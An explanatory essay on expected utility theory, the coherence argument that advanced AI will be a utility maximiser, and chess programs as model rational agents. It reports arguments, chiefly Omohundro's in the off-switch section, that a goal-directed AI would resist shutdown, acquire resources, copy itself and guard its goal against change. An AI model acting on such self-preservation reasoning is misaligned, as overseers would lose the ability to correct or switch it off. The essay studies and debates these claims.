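# Rational agents as maximisers of fixed preferences, and what coherence arguments show about artificial agents

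## What it means to act as if maximising fixed preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. In the standard version, expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks the possible outcomes, has beliefs about how likely each one is, and takes the option that does best on average by its own ranking. Economists use this theory to model people who gamble or buy insurance, and many philosophers treat it as an account of rational choice. Since the late 2000s, some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that very capable AI systems will be maximisers of the kind the theory describes. Their reasoning, known as a coherence argument, is that an agent which departs from the theory will make choices that are worse by its own standards, and that very capable systems will not make such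 choices.

The idea of maximising fixed preferences rests on a traditional view of rationality. As Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Reason and Preference*, this view holds that people act rationally insofar as they act effectively to achieve their ends given their beliefs. The ends can be anything. They are always someone's ends, but they need not be selfish. Someone trying to set up fair institutions must rank outcomes and weigh chances, just as a gambler must.

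### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The theory starts from comparisons between pairs of options. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it likes A at least as much as B. If it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, it (strictly) prefers A. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them. Together, these comparisons make up the agent's preference relation.

Economists often treat a preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose one thing over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a judgement about which option is better, which explains the choice. The first, behavioural reading is convenient for AI systems because it leaves open whether a machine makes judgements at all. The philosopher Adam Bales adopts it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023)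 because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, not to ascribe mental states to them.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller only ever chooses between cities outright, any three numbers in the right order will do, such as 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, or 0, 1 and 100. But the ranking alone does not settle how the traveller should gamble. Suppose the alternative to Bangkok is a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The toss averages 1 on the first set of numbers, the same as Bangkok, and 50 on the second, far more than Bangkok.

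The remedy is to ask about gambles directly. A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

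1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75

Bangkok therefore also gets a utility of 0.75, and the numbers now carry information about risk. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6, so a traveller who maximises expected utility will turn it down and go to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 90 per cent, the same traveller will take the lottery. Outside textbooks, the probabilities are usually not stated, and the agent has to use its own degrees of belief instead.

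Utility in this sense is a number that represents a ranking, whatever that ranking is, rather than an amount of money or pleasure. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992), a survey written for AI researchers, recounts how Jeremy Bentham had defined utility as the amount of pleasure an action produced minus the amount of pain. Explaining ordinary behaviour with that definition meant inventing exotic pleasures and pains, so economists dropped the psychology but continued to treat agents as maximising utility. The economist Peter Hammond argues in *Rationality in Economics* that this change reduced rationality to little more than a test of consistency. He thinks consistency cannot be enough, since an agent could consistently minimise what it is rational to maximise.

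### The four axioms

Which rankings can be represented in this way? The usual answer consists of four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences among lotteries.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness rules out cases where the agent has no ranking of the two.

Transitivity requires that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A traveller who preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff would violate it, and would have trouble choosing a destination because they would prefer another city to whichever one they picked. Doyle points out that completeness and transitivity together guarantee that any finite set of options contains at least one that the agent likes at least as much as every other.

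Continuity requires that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Many people object that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, in return for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of being killed by a car.

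Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, they should also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and a week at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and a week at home. The economist Paul Samuelson defended the axiom in 1952 with an argument that Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reconstructs roughly as follows. If the coin toss results in a week at home, it makes no difference which gamble the traveller took. The traveller can therefore ignore that outcome and compare only Bangkok and Amsterdam when choosing.

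John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Such results are called representation theorems. An agent that fits this description is *coherent* in the sense relevant to the coherence argument.

The axioms constrain an agent's preferences at one moment, so calling those preferences "fixed" adds an assumption. Doyle says explicitly that preferences may change over time and that his survey covers only those an agent has at an instant. Arguments about AI usually concern long series of choices, so they need an agent whose ranking stays the same. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes such an agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). It moves through a branching tree of choices and chance events, and at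 every fork it compares the branches by the same ranking, which doesn't depend on its past choices or on the set of alternatives it faces.

### Maximising without calculating

None of this requires the agent to work anything out. In Doyle's account, a choice is rational if the agent likes the option it takes at least as much as every alternative, however it came to take it. A fixed rule that gives the same answer in all circumstances therefore yields a rational choice whenever that answer happens to be the best one. Similarly, a traveller may be perfectly rational in copying, without much thought, a like-minded companion who knows the country better. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational, and reserves "explicitly rational" for choices an agent makes by calculating and comparing. He adds that designers of AI systems normally want the implicit kind because they expect it to take less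 computation.

Economists had reached the same position decades earlier. In a 1948 paper that Starmer quotes at length, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage hypothesised that people behave *as if* they calculated and compared expected utilities. They held that the only test of this hypothesis was whether it predicted behaviour well enough, so they dismissed in advance the complaint that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. Hammond mentions an even starker case from biology: biologists ascribe to genes the objective of surviving into future organisms, though genes are not aware of anything.

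### Four claims that run together

"Rational agents maximise expected utility" can therefore mean several different things, and writers slide between them easily. At least four claims are in play:

- An agent's choices can be described as maximising utility.
- An agent's choices ought to have that form.
- The choices of advanced AI systems will have that form.
- The agent contains a stored goal, something like a utility function written down inside it, and this goal drives its choices.

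Morris and Ripstein describe a tension between the claim about description and the claim about what agents ought to do. An economist who wants to explain behaviour assumes that people are rational and infers their preferences from their choices. Someone giving advice starts from a person's preferences, works out what it would be rational to do, and has to allow that the person may not do it. If preferences were simply whatever choices revealed, it would be hard to say that anyone had failed in this way.

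Getting from how agents ought to behave to how they will behave takes an extra premise. In a second paper, from 1952, Friedman and Savage suggested that people probably tend to obey the axioms, because they find them appealing and would not deliberately violate them. Starmer objects that this does not follow. One would also have to show that people rarely act against principles they accept. A prediction about machines needs a linking premise too, probably a different one, because engineers and training shape a machine's behaviour in ways that have no close parallel in a shopper or a gambler.

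The remaining question is whether an agent that acts as if it were maximising utility has a stored goal. Decision theorists have long disagreed about this kind of question, and Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the dispute as one between realists and constructivists. Realists hold that utility measures something psychologically real, such as how strongly the agent desires an outcome. Constructivists hold that the utility function is only a convenient summary of preferences, and that an agent that violates the axioms has no utility function. A representation theorem does not settle the dispute, because it shows only that the agent can be represented as a maximiser, which, as Thoma notes, is compatible with representing the same agent in some other way.

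Developers usually train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the agent accordingly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that the reward is often not what the trained agent wants, especially when the agent meets circumstances unlike those of its training. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the more radical possibility that an advanced system might have no single final goal, and that its behaviour might come from many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by a particular context. Doyle adds that when a system does have preferences, they can differ from its designer's for several reasons. The designer may make a mistake or build competing agents on purpose, or the system may revise its preferences as it gains experience.

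### The coherence argument, step by step

A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The stock example is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. With that term in hand, the argument runs:

1. Agents that do not maximise expected utility follow dominated strategies, at least in some situations.
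2. Advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue their goals in ways that are dangerous to people.

Bales traces roughly this reasoning to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who developed it from 2015. Bales also points out that step 1 needs four separate arguments, because maximising expected utility amounts to satisfying all four axioms. For each axiom, a defender must show that an agent which violates it is open to a sure loss. Five other sections bear on this step. They cover how consistent choices yield a utility function, sure-loss arguments, whether a rational agent must rank every pair of options, artificial agents designed with gaps in their preferences, and whether an agent's preferences have to stay fixed over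 time.

Step 2 is a forecast, and Bales sets out the case for it. On this argument, developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the most capable systems and discard the rest, and use AI to speed up the process. If being open to sure losses makes systems less competent, this effort should tend to remove it. Levine adds that competition could favour agents well modelled as maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. A later section discusses how strong these pressures are.

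Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The section on language models' choices and forecasts also compares step 3 with existing AI systems.

Step 4 is the first step that involves danger. The usual reasoning is that an agent will seek certain things whatever its final goal, because they are useful for almost any goal. These include staying in operation, since an agent that has been shut down cannot pursue its goal, as well as resources and information. Tarsney groups most of these under the heading of power and builds a formal account of when an agent would seek it. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", though not one about the agent's final goals. He mentions the coherence argument as one possible ground for the assumption, but is sceptical of that argument. Bales adds the requirement that knowing a system behaves as if it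 maximised expected utility must help people predict what it will actually do. Three later sections examine this link between being a maximiser and pursuing goals. They cover the chess program as a model of a rational agent, how easily any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility, and whether the preferences researchers measure in a language model predict how it behaves.

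## The chess program as a model of a rational agent

A chess program is the standard example of an agent that acts on fixed preferences. It pursues one aim extremely well, and its methods are well understood because people wrote the program. How closely other rational agents resemble it depends on how the program picks a move.

### How the program picks a move

The program lists the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, producing a branching tree of continuations. In principle it could follow every branch to the end of the game. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, a result that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913 (Hammond 2025, *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*). If a win for White scores 1, a draw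 0 and a win for Black −1, White should always move to the position with the highest score and Black to the one with the lowest. Players and computers can work out these true scores only for fairly simple positions, such as those with a forced checkmate a few moves away or with no more than seven pieces left.

Everywhere else the program has to stop searching and estimate how good the position is, using an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that turns a position into a number. A simple traditional version counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts the opponent's total. The program works backwards from these numbers using a rule called minimax. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it picks the move with the best worst-case result.

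Suppose the program has three moves available and searches only as far as the opponent's reply:

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's two possible replies | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 or −1 | −1 |
| b | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| c | 5 or −4 | −4 |

Move c could lead to the highest score in the table, but a competent opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with −4. Move a lets the opponent limit the program to −1. Move b guarantees at least 1, so the program plays b. In a deeper search, it repeats this calculation up the tree, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where the program moves.

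This differs a little from maximising expected utility, which would also take account of how likely each reply is. Say that the opponent chooses the weaker reply with probability p, whichever move the program makes, and treat the scores as utilities. The expected scores are then:

- a: 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
- b: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p
- c: 5p − 4(1 − p) = 9p − 4

Once p is greater than 5/8, c is the best move. An expected utility maximiser would therefore gamble against a careless enough opponent, whereas minimax in effect sets p to zero. Minimax's choice depends only on the order of the scores, while the 5/8 threshold also depends on how far apart they are. Some programs do use averages. In Monte Carlo tree search, as Hammond describes it, the program simulates many partly random games from a position and scores the position by their average result.

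The goal of a chess program is to win, and the score from its evaluation function is a stand-in for that goal that the program can compute. A high score doesn't always lead to a win. A program that only counts pieces will take a queen even if this allows a checkmate just beyond the end of its search. It may also give up pawns to postpone the loss of a queen, because a loss that falls outside the search doesn't affect the score. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Deeper search and better evaluation make the score a better guide to winning, but even superhuman programs rely on estimates. So a chess program maximises its score more or less exactly, in the minimax sense, but how well it pursues victory depends on how well the score tracks it.

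### Treating the program as if it wanted to win

An opponent usually knows none of these details but can still anticipate many of the program's moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to explain why in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess computer to introduce three ways of predicting what a system will do.

A predictor who takes the physical stance uses the laws of nature. One could in principle trace the electrical input through the machine until it printed a move, though Dennett thought this would be a pointless amount of work. The physical stance is mainly useful for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a computer with no power will not respond.

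From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. A programmer who knows the code can work out the program's move by following the instructions. Dennett points out that this method works at several levels of detail, from transistors up to the routines that generate and test strategies. The prediction fails if the machine malfunctions.

From the intentional stance, the predictor treats the machine as rational. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) later described how to do this. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes. In Dennett's example, the computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would eventually lead to the loss of a rook, which it does not want.

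The method works on chess computers because programmers have designed them to find good moves. If a move is clearly best, a well-designed program will probably find it, however it works internally. Dennett noted that the prediction can fail if the design has flaws, if no single move is best, or if the person predicting isn't good enough to find the best move. The last condition matters much more now than it did in 1971, because even a grandmaster often cannot guess a superhuman engine's next move, though almost anyone can predict that the engine will win.

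Dennett thinks it is misplaced to ask whether the computer really wants to win. The calculation is the same whether one speaks of the machine's desires or its goal specifications, and anyone who refuses to treat it as rational can "accept its checkmates". He takes the same stance toward a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. The stance is useful because it applies so widely, but for the same reason its success with a system reveals little about how that system works. Dennett himself called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because the machine, unlike any person or animal, only plays chess.

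The philosopher Stephen Stich attacks the assumption of rationality in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of a much older essay. He argues that people are not ideally rational and that we cope with this easily in everyday life. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. A strict version of Dennett's stance rules out that explanation, because an ideally rational system never makes mistakes in reasoning.

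Dennett knew that people predict mistakes. His example was a spectator at a chess game who says that a player will forget about the knight once the queen has moved. He held that such forecasts are loose generalisations about human frailty, and that anyone who made them rigorous would end up taking the design or physical stance. He also worried about building mistakes into the theory of belief, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to a certain number of illegal moves still counts as legal. Stich replied that one can study reasoners with particular weaknesses in memory or inference without treating their errors as correct. He thought that people judge others by comparison with themselves rather than with an ideal, which is why familiar mistakes don't puzzle them.

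Stich seems to be right about prediction. An opponent who knows that a program searches only six moves ahead can set a trap that takes effect on the seventh move, and will do better than one who assumes perfect play. Treating the program as a pure maximiser is a good first guess, but it is less accurate where the program has a systematic weakness.

### From "as if" to "as if programmed"

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman gave a general defence of "as if" descriptions, using the example of an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best path of every ball, judges the angles exactly by eye and does the calculations extremely fast. Nobody thinks players do this, but Friedman trusted the assumption because a player who could not somehow get nearly the same results would not be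 an expert. He argued similarly that businesses behave as if they were maximising their returns, because those that fall too far short tend not to survive.

Saying that a rational agent acts as if someone had programmed it to satisfy fixed preferences suggests a good deal more than Friedman's claim, because a program is a mechanism. If a stored goal produces an agent's behaviour, the goal will presumably also guide it in situations that nobody has yet observed. Friedman's argument does not support that prediction. Suppose the billiard player moves to a slightly sloping table. A machine that calculated every shot from the laws of motion could add the slope to its formulas. The human expert, whose skill has been observed only on level tables, would probably miss for a while.

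Stich recounts a related example of Dennett's, in which two robots both act like a woman named Mary. Ruth closely copies Mary's internal processes, while Sally uses a quite different computational strategy to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to either robot predicts its actions equally well. An observer who has only seen the robots act cannot infer which program each is running, but may need to know this to predict how each will fail. The word "programmed" tends to obscure the difference between how an agent behaves and how it works internally.

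### What the designers settle in advance

A chess program's goal comes from the rules, which define winning, and from the designers, who tell the program how to score the results. If the designers score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and have the program average over games, they have decided that a draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A human player who needs only a draw to take a tournament may value it as highly as a win, but the program will keep scoring it as 0 until someone changes the number. People have no comparable specification of their goals. Trained AI systems are an intermediate case, because developers choose the reward but the resulting system may not pursue it.

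The program also assigns a number to every position it evaluates. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so at a fixed search depth the program's ranking of positions is complete. The ranking is also transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. The program satisfies these two axioms from the previous section because its designers gave it numbers to compare, so its success hardly shows that an agent without such numbers would be irrational.

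Scoring everything on one scale is clearly a good idea in chess, and the best chess players all work this way. Chess has a single underlying goal that fixes how much each advantage is worth. There is a correct answer to whether a safer king makes up for a lost knight, because perfect play from that position leads to a definite result. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may have no further goal that settles how to trade one against the other, so the chess example doesn't help us decide whether that person is making a mistake.

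If a chess program runs for another minute, it may reverse its ranking of two moves because its estimate of where they lead has changed. Its preferences are still fixed, since it ranks wins, draws and losses as before. Someone who saw only the moves could easily mistake the reversal for a change in preferences.

### Decisions that nobody can model in full

The most artificial feature of chess may be that its rules fix the full list of possible outcomes in advance. Hammond's paper is about agents who lack such a list. He starts with an ordinary decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or an uncertain event occurs. Each path ends in a consequence with a utility. An agent with unlimited computing power would start at the ends and work backwards, averaging utilities over uncertain events and choosing the best branch at each decision.

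Real trees are often too big for this, so the agent cuts some branches short. At each cut it puts an estimate of the expected utility that a complete analysis of the missing part would have given. Hammond notes that a chess player who looks only a few moves ahead is using a tree of this kind. The evaluation function supplies the estimates.

A second difficulty is that the tree may leave out possibilities. Hammond illustrates this with the Sirens of Homer's *Odyssey*, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. A naive sailor believes he has two options, a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about the danger, then about blocking the crew's ears with wax, and finally about having himself tied to the mast so that he can listen and survive. Each piece of advice adds branches that were not in the sailor's tree. Hammond calls a tree that grows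 this way "enlivened".

An agent cannot list possibilities that it has not thought of, but it can allow for their existence. In Hammond's model, a step in the tree may have some probability η of leading somewhere new, and the agent attaches a rough estimate to whatever it would find there. The value of taking the step is then:

(1 − η) × value of the familiar continuation + η × estimated value of the unfamiliar one

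Suppose a sailor who has never heard of the Sirens values the short route at 10 and the detour at 6, and so prefers the short route. If the sailor then allows a 10 per cent chance of some unknown trouble near the island, and values that outcome at −50, the short route is worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and the detour is better.

Hammond's main result is that his earlier characterisations of expected utility maximisation still hold for these growing, cut-off trees, provided the agent uses estimates at the cuts. He recommends building a limited model with such estimates, choosing the best option in it, and being ready to revise the model before the next decision. Old outcomes keep their utilities, and the agent assigns utilities to new ones as they turn up. The agent therefore still has a form of fixed preference, although it no longer starts with a complete list of what it might want.

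The result does not show where the agent can get good estimates. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require some justification for these estimates and for the agent's utilities and probabilities. Without that justification, an agent can choose perfectly within a terrible model. His example is Vladimir Kramnik, who played a match against the chess program Deep Fritz in 2006, while he was world champion. In the second game Kramnik moved his queen and allowed checkmate on the next move, a threat that far weaker players would have noticed. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line several moves earlier and recalculated it many times. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on this plan and never updated his picture of the game to include the mate. The blunder came from what his model left out, and there is no reason to think that he had stopped wanting to win.

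### The chess machine and its off switch

Writers on AI risk use the chess machine for a different purpose. Omohundro, whose work helped start the coherence argument, chose it because it seems harmless. The speaker before him at a conference, who discussed the ethics of military robots, had joked that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro replies that even a chess robot will resist shutdown unless its designers are very careful.

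*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies step 4 of the coherence argument to chess. A machine that is off plays no chess, so it should try to stay on. It should also try to gain resources, copy itself and improve its algorithms if doing so would help it play more or better chess. Finally, it should protect its goal. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), someone tries to make the machine play checkers as well, and it resists because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions, including a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he considers them rare in practice.

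Chess engines have been superhuman for many years, but they do not try to stop users from closing the program, or shut down other software to free up memory for their search. The usual explanation is that an engine represents only the game. Its search tree contains moves such as taking a knight or castling, but no actions that would protect a power cable. A faster or deeper search finds better chess moves but adds no new kinds of action.

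Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a research project's blog, turns this explanation into a general objection. The author doubts that a chess program, rather than its designers, has goals, but accepts talk of its goals in Dennett's sense. Even then, the author thinks, those goals have meaning only within the search space the designers defined, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue them by acting on the outside world.

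A chess program's search space limits what it can plan, but the program still runs on a physical computer, and its computations have effects there. An evolutionary algorithm that played tic-tac-toe once learned to create a board so large that competing programs crashed while trying to handle it. It could learn this without any concept of a computer or a crash, because the training process favoured whatever won.

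The objection is convincing for ordinary chess engines, though, and it shows that the meaning of "the goal" has shifted. A minimax program ranks the possible results of the current game. Shutdown is not one of those results, so it has no score. The goal of Omohundro's machine is that there be plenty of good chess in the future. To act on that goal, the machine would need a model of the world that included itself and its off switch, and some means of affecting them. Dennett's stance does not justify treating an ordinary engine as if it had this second goal. He recommends the stance where there is reason to think a system's design is close to optimal, and engineers have optimised chess engines for positions on a board. The fact that an engine plays as if it wanted to win is therefore no reason to expect clever behaviour when someone tries to switch it off.

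Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes the case that matters most to Omohundro. It agrees that a program may well find the tactics he describes if its designers give it actions beyond the game. The post's example is a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and that might kill its opponent if someone taught it chess. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both could accept that a chess engine is safe because of what it cannot represent or do, and that a system that models the wider world and can act in it lacks this protection. The behaviour of chess engines provides very little evidence about whether such a system would also have a goal that gave it a reason to resist.

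## How consistent choices yield a utility function

Programmers give a chess program the numbers it compares. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead showed how to derive a utility function from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences are consistent in four specific ways.

### The theorem

The theory starts with a finite list of outcomes and every possible lottery over them. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, X ≻ Y that it prefers X, and X ~ Y that it is indifferent. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Y is a lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Y otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which X assigns three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and Y assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A mixture of 60 per cent X and 40 per cent Y then gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The theory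 treats this two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with those probabilities.

In symbols, the four axioms are, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: for any p between 0 and 1, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z. If X ~ Y, the agent is also indifferent between the two mixtures.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

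An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries X and Y:

X ≿ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

Here EU(X) is the expected utility of X. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way equals au + b, for some numbers a > 0 and b.

Li wrote the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, so a computer has checked every step from the axioms to the conclusion. But the computer cannot check that the axioms are the intended ones, and small changes in their wording can matter a great deal. Li's continuity axiom also covers cases where the agent is indifferent between X and Y. In those cases, it requires the agent to prefer some mixture of X and Z to X itself, although Z is worse than X. Independence rules this out, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries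 can satisfy all of Li's axioms. This is why the version above places Y strictly between X and Z.

### Building the function

Suppose the prizes in a raffle are a piano (A), a bicycle (B) and an umbrella (C), and an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between the bicycle for certain and a lottery that yields either the piano or the umbrella. The agent takes the lottery when the chance of the piano is 90 per cent, but takes the bicycle when the chance is 50 per cent. After further questions, we find that it is indifferent at 70 per cent. The bicycle therefore has a utility of 0.7, by the same method that gave Bangkok 0.75.

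We can use these numbers to predict choices that the agent has not yet faced. In one such choice, the agent can take either a coin toss between the bicycle and the umbrella or a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the piano and the umbrella otherwise. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the lottery 0.4, so the agent should choose the lottery. In another, it can take either a coin toss between the piano and the bicycle or a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the piano and the umbrella otherwise. The coin toss now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the lottery 0.8, so the agent should choose the coin toss.

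The proof works the same way for any finite list of outcomes. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from a worst, w, to a best, b. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between everything, and we can give every outcome the same number. Otherwise, independence guarantees that among lotteries that yield only b or w, the agent always prefers a higher chance of b.

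For any outcome x that the agent ranks strictly between b and w, the agent prefers x to the lottery when the chance of b is 0, and prefers the lottery when the chance is 1. As the chance rises, the preference must change at some threshold. The agent can't strictly prefer the lottery at the threshold, because by continuity it would still prefer the lottery at a slightly lower chance of b, and the threshold would have been lower. Similar reasoning rules out a strict preference for x. By completeness, the agent must then be indifferent, and the chance of b at the threshold is u(x).

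Finally, replace each outcome in a lottery with the mixture of b and w that the agent likes exactly as much. By independence, none of these replacements makes the lottery better or worse. If the lottery originally gave outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent now has a chance of b equal to

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and gets w otherwise. This sum is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of b, it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse is easier, because an agent that ranks lotteries by averaging fixed numbers automatically satisfies the four axioms.

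Setting the piano at 1 and the umbrella at 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, the piano, bicycle and umbrella get 30, 27 and 20, and the predictions stay the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot a day is. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the prizes in order but changes the predictions. The coin toss between the piano and the bicycle would now have an expected utility of 0.745, and the agent would wrongly appear to prefer the 80 per cent chance of the piano.

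So the claim that an agent likes the piano twice as much as something else is meaningless, although we can compare the gaps between utilities. On any permitted scale, the step from umbrella to bicycle is 7/3 the size of the step from bicycle to piano. We can't compare two agents' utilities either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers with the same preferences. The same utility function represents both, even though one is delighted by Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option.

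A utility function is therefore best seen as a compact description of how an agent chooses. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and without any axioms we would have to record the agent's choice for each pair. If its preferences are complete and transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so we could not list the agent's choices between them, but if the agent satisfies all four axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe those choices. The theorem does not restrict what the ten numbers are.

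### What each axiom contributes

If completeness fails, the threshold argument no longer works, because an agent that prefers neither option may have a preferential gap between them rather than be indifferent. A single utility function ranks every pair, so representing a gap takes a family of functions. The agent then prefers X to Y only if every function in the family gives X a higher expected utility. Suppose one function assigns 1 to the piano and 0.5 to the bicycle, while another assigns the reverse. The agent then has no ranking of the two prizes, and adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't give it one. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a family of utility functions for incomplete preferences in a quantum setting. It quotes the economist Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

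Transitivity is needed to rank the outcomes. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would need a utility function with u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers can satisfy. The theorem does not show whether such an agent must also suffer a sure loss.

Without continuity, some outcomes may matter infinitely more than others. For example, an agent might always pick the option with the lowest chance of death and look at money only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but no utility function fits them. If a function gave death 0, ten dollars 1 and no money some number x below 1, a gamble with a one-in-a-million risk of death that otherwise pays ten dollars would have an expected utility of 0.999999. If x is lower than that, maximising expected utility means taking the gamble, which the agent would refuse. Otherwise, the same mismatch appears with a smaller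 risk of death. Representing the agent's preferences takes two numbers for each option, one for the risk of death and one for money, with the second compared only when the first is tied.

Independence is the reason for taking an average. An agent might satisfy the other axioms and give every lottery a number, but work out that number differently. Take an agent that values the prizes at 1, 0.7 and 0 but is cautious, and squares its chances of doing better than the worst possible result. It scores an 80 per cent chance of the piano, with the umbrella otherwise, at 0.8² = 0.64, so it prefers the bicycle for certain at 0.7. Now mix each option half and half with the piano:

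| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% piano, 50% bicycle | 0.7 + 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.775 |
| 90% piano, 10% umbrella | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 |

The agent's preference has reversed, which independence forbids. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this general kind, in which a separate function represents how willing an agent is to accept risks for chances of something good.

These failures correspond roughly to three of the four major challenges to expected utility theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Goods that an agent cannot compare challenge completeness, infinite values challenge continuity, and risk aversion challenges independence. The fourth challenge is that an agent may have no precise probabilities for what will happen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but later theorists tried to derive them.

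### Deriving probabilities as well

The statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts in 1954. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as a wet stroll if it rains and a pleasant one if it does not. Preferences between acts can reveal beliefs. If an agent would rather win a given prize when a coin lands heads than when it lands tails, it presumably thinks heads is more likely.

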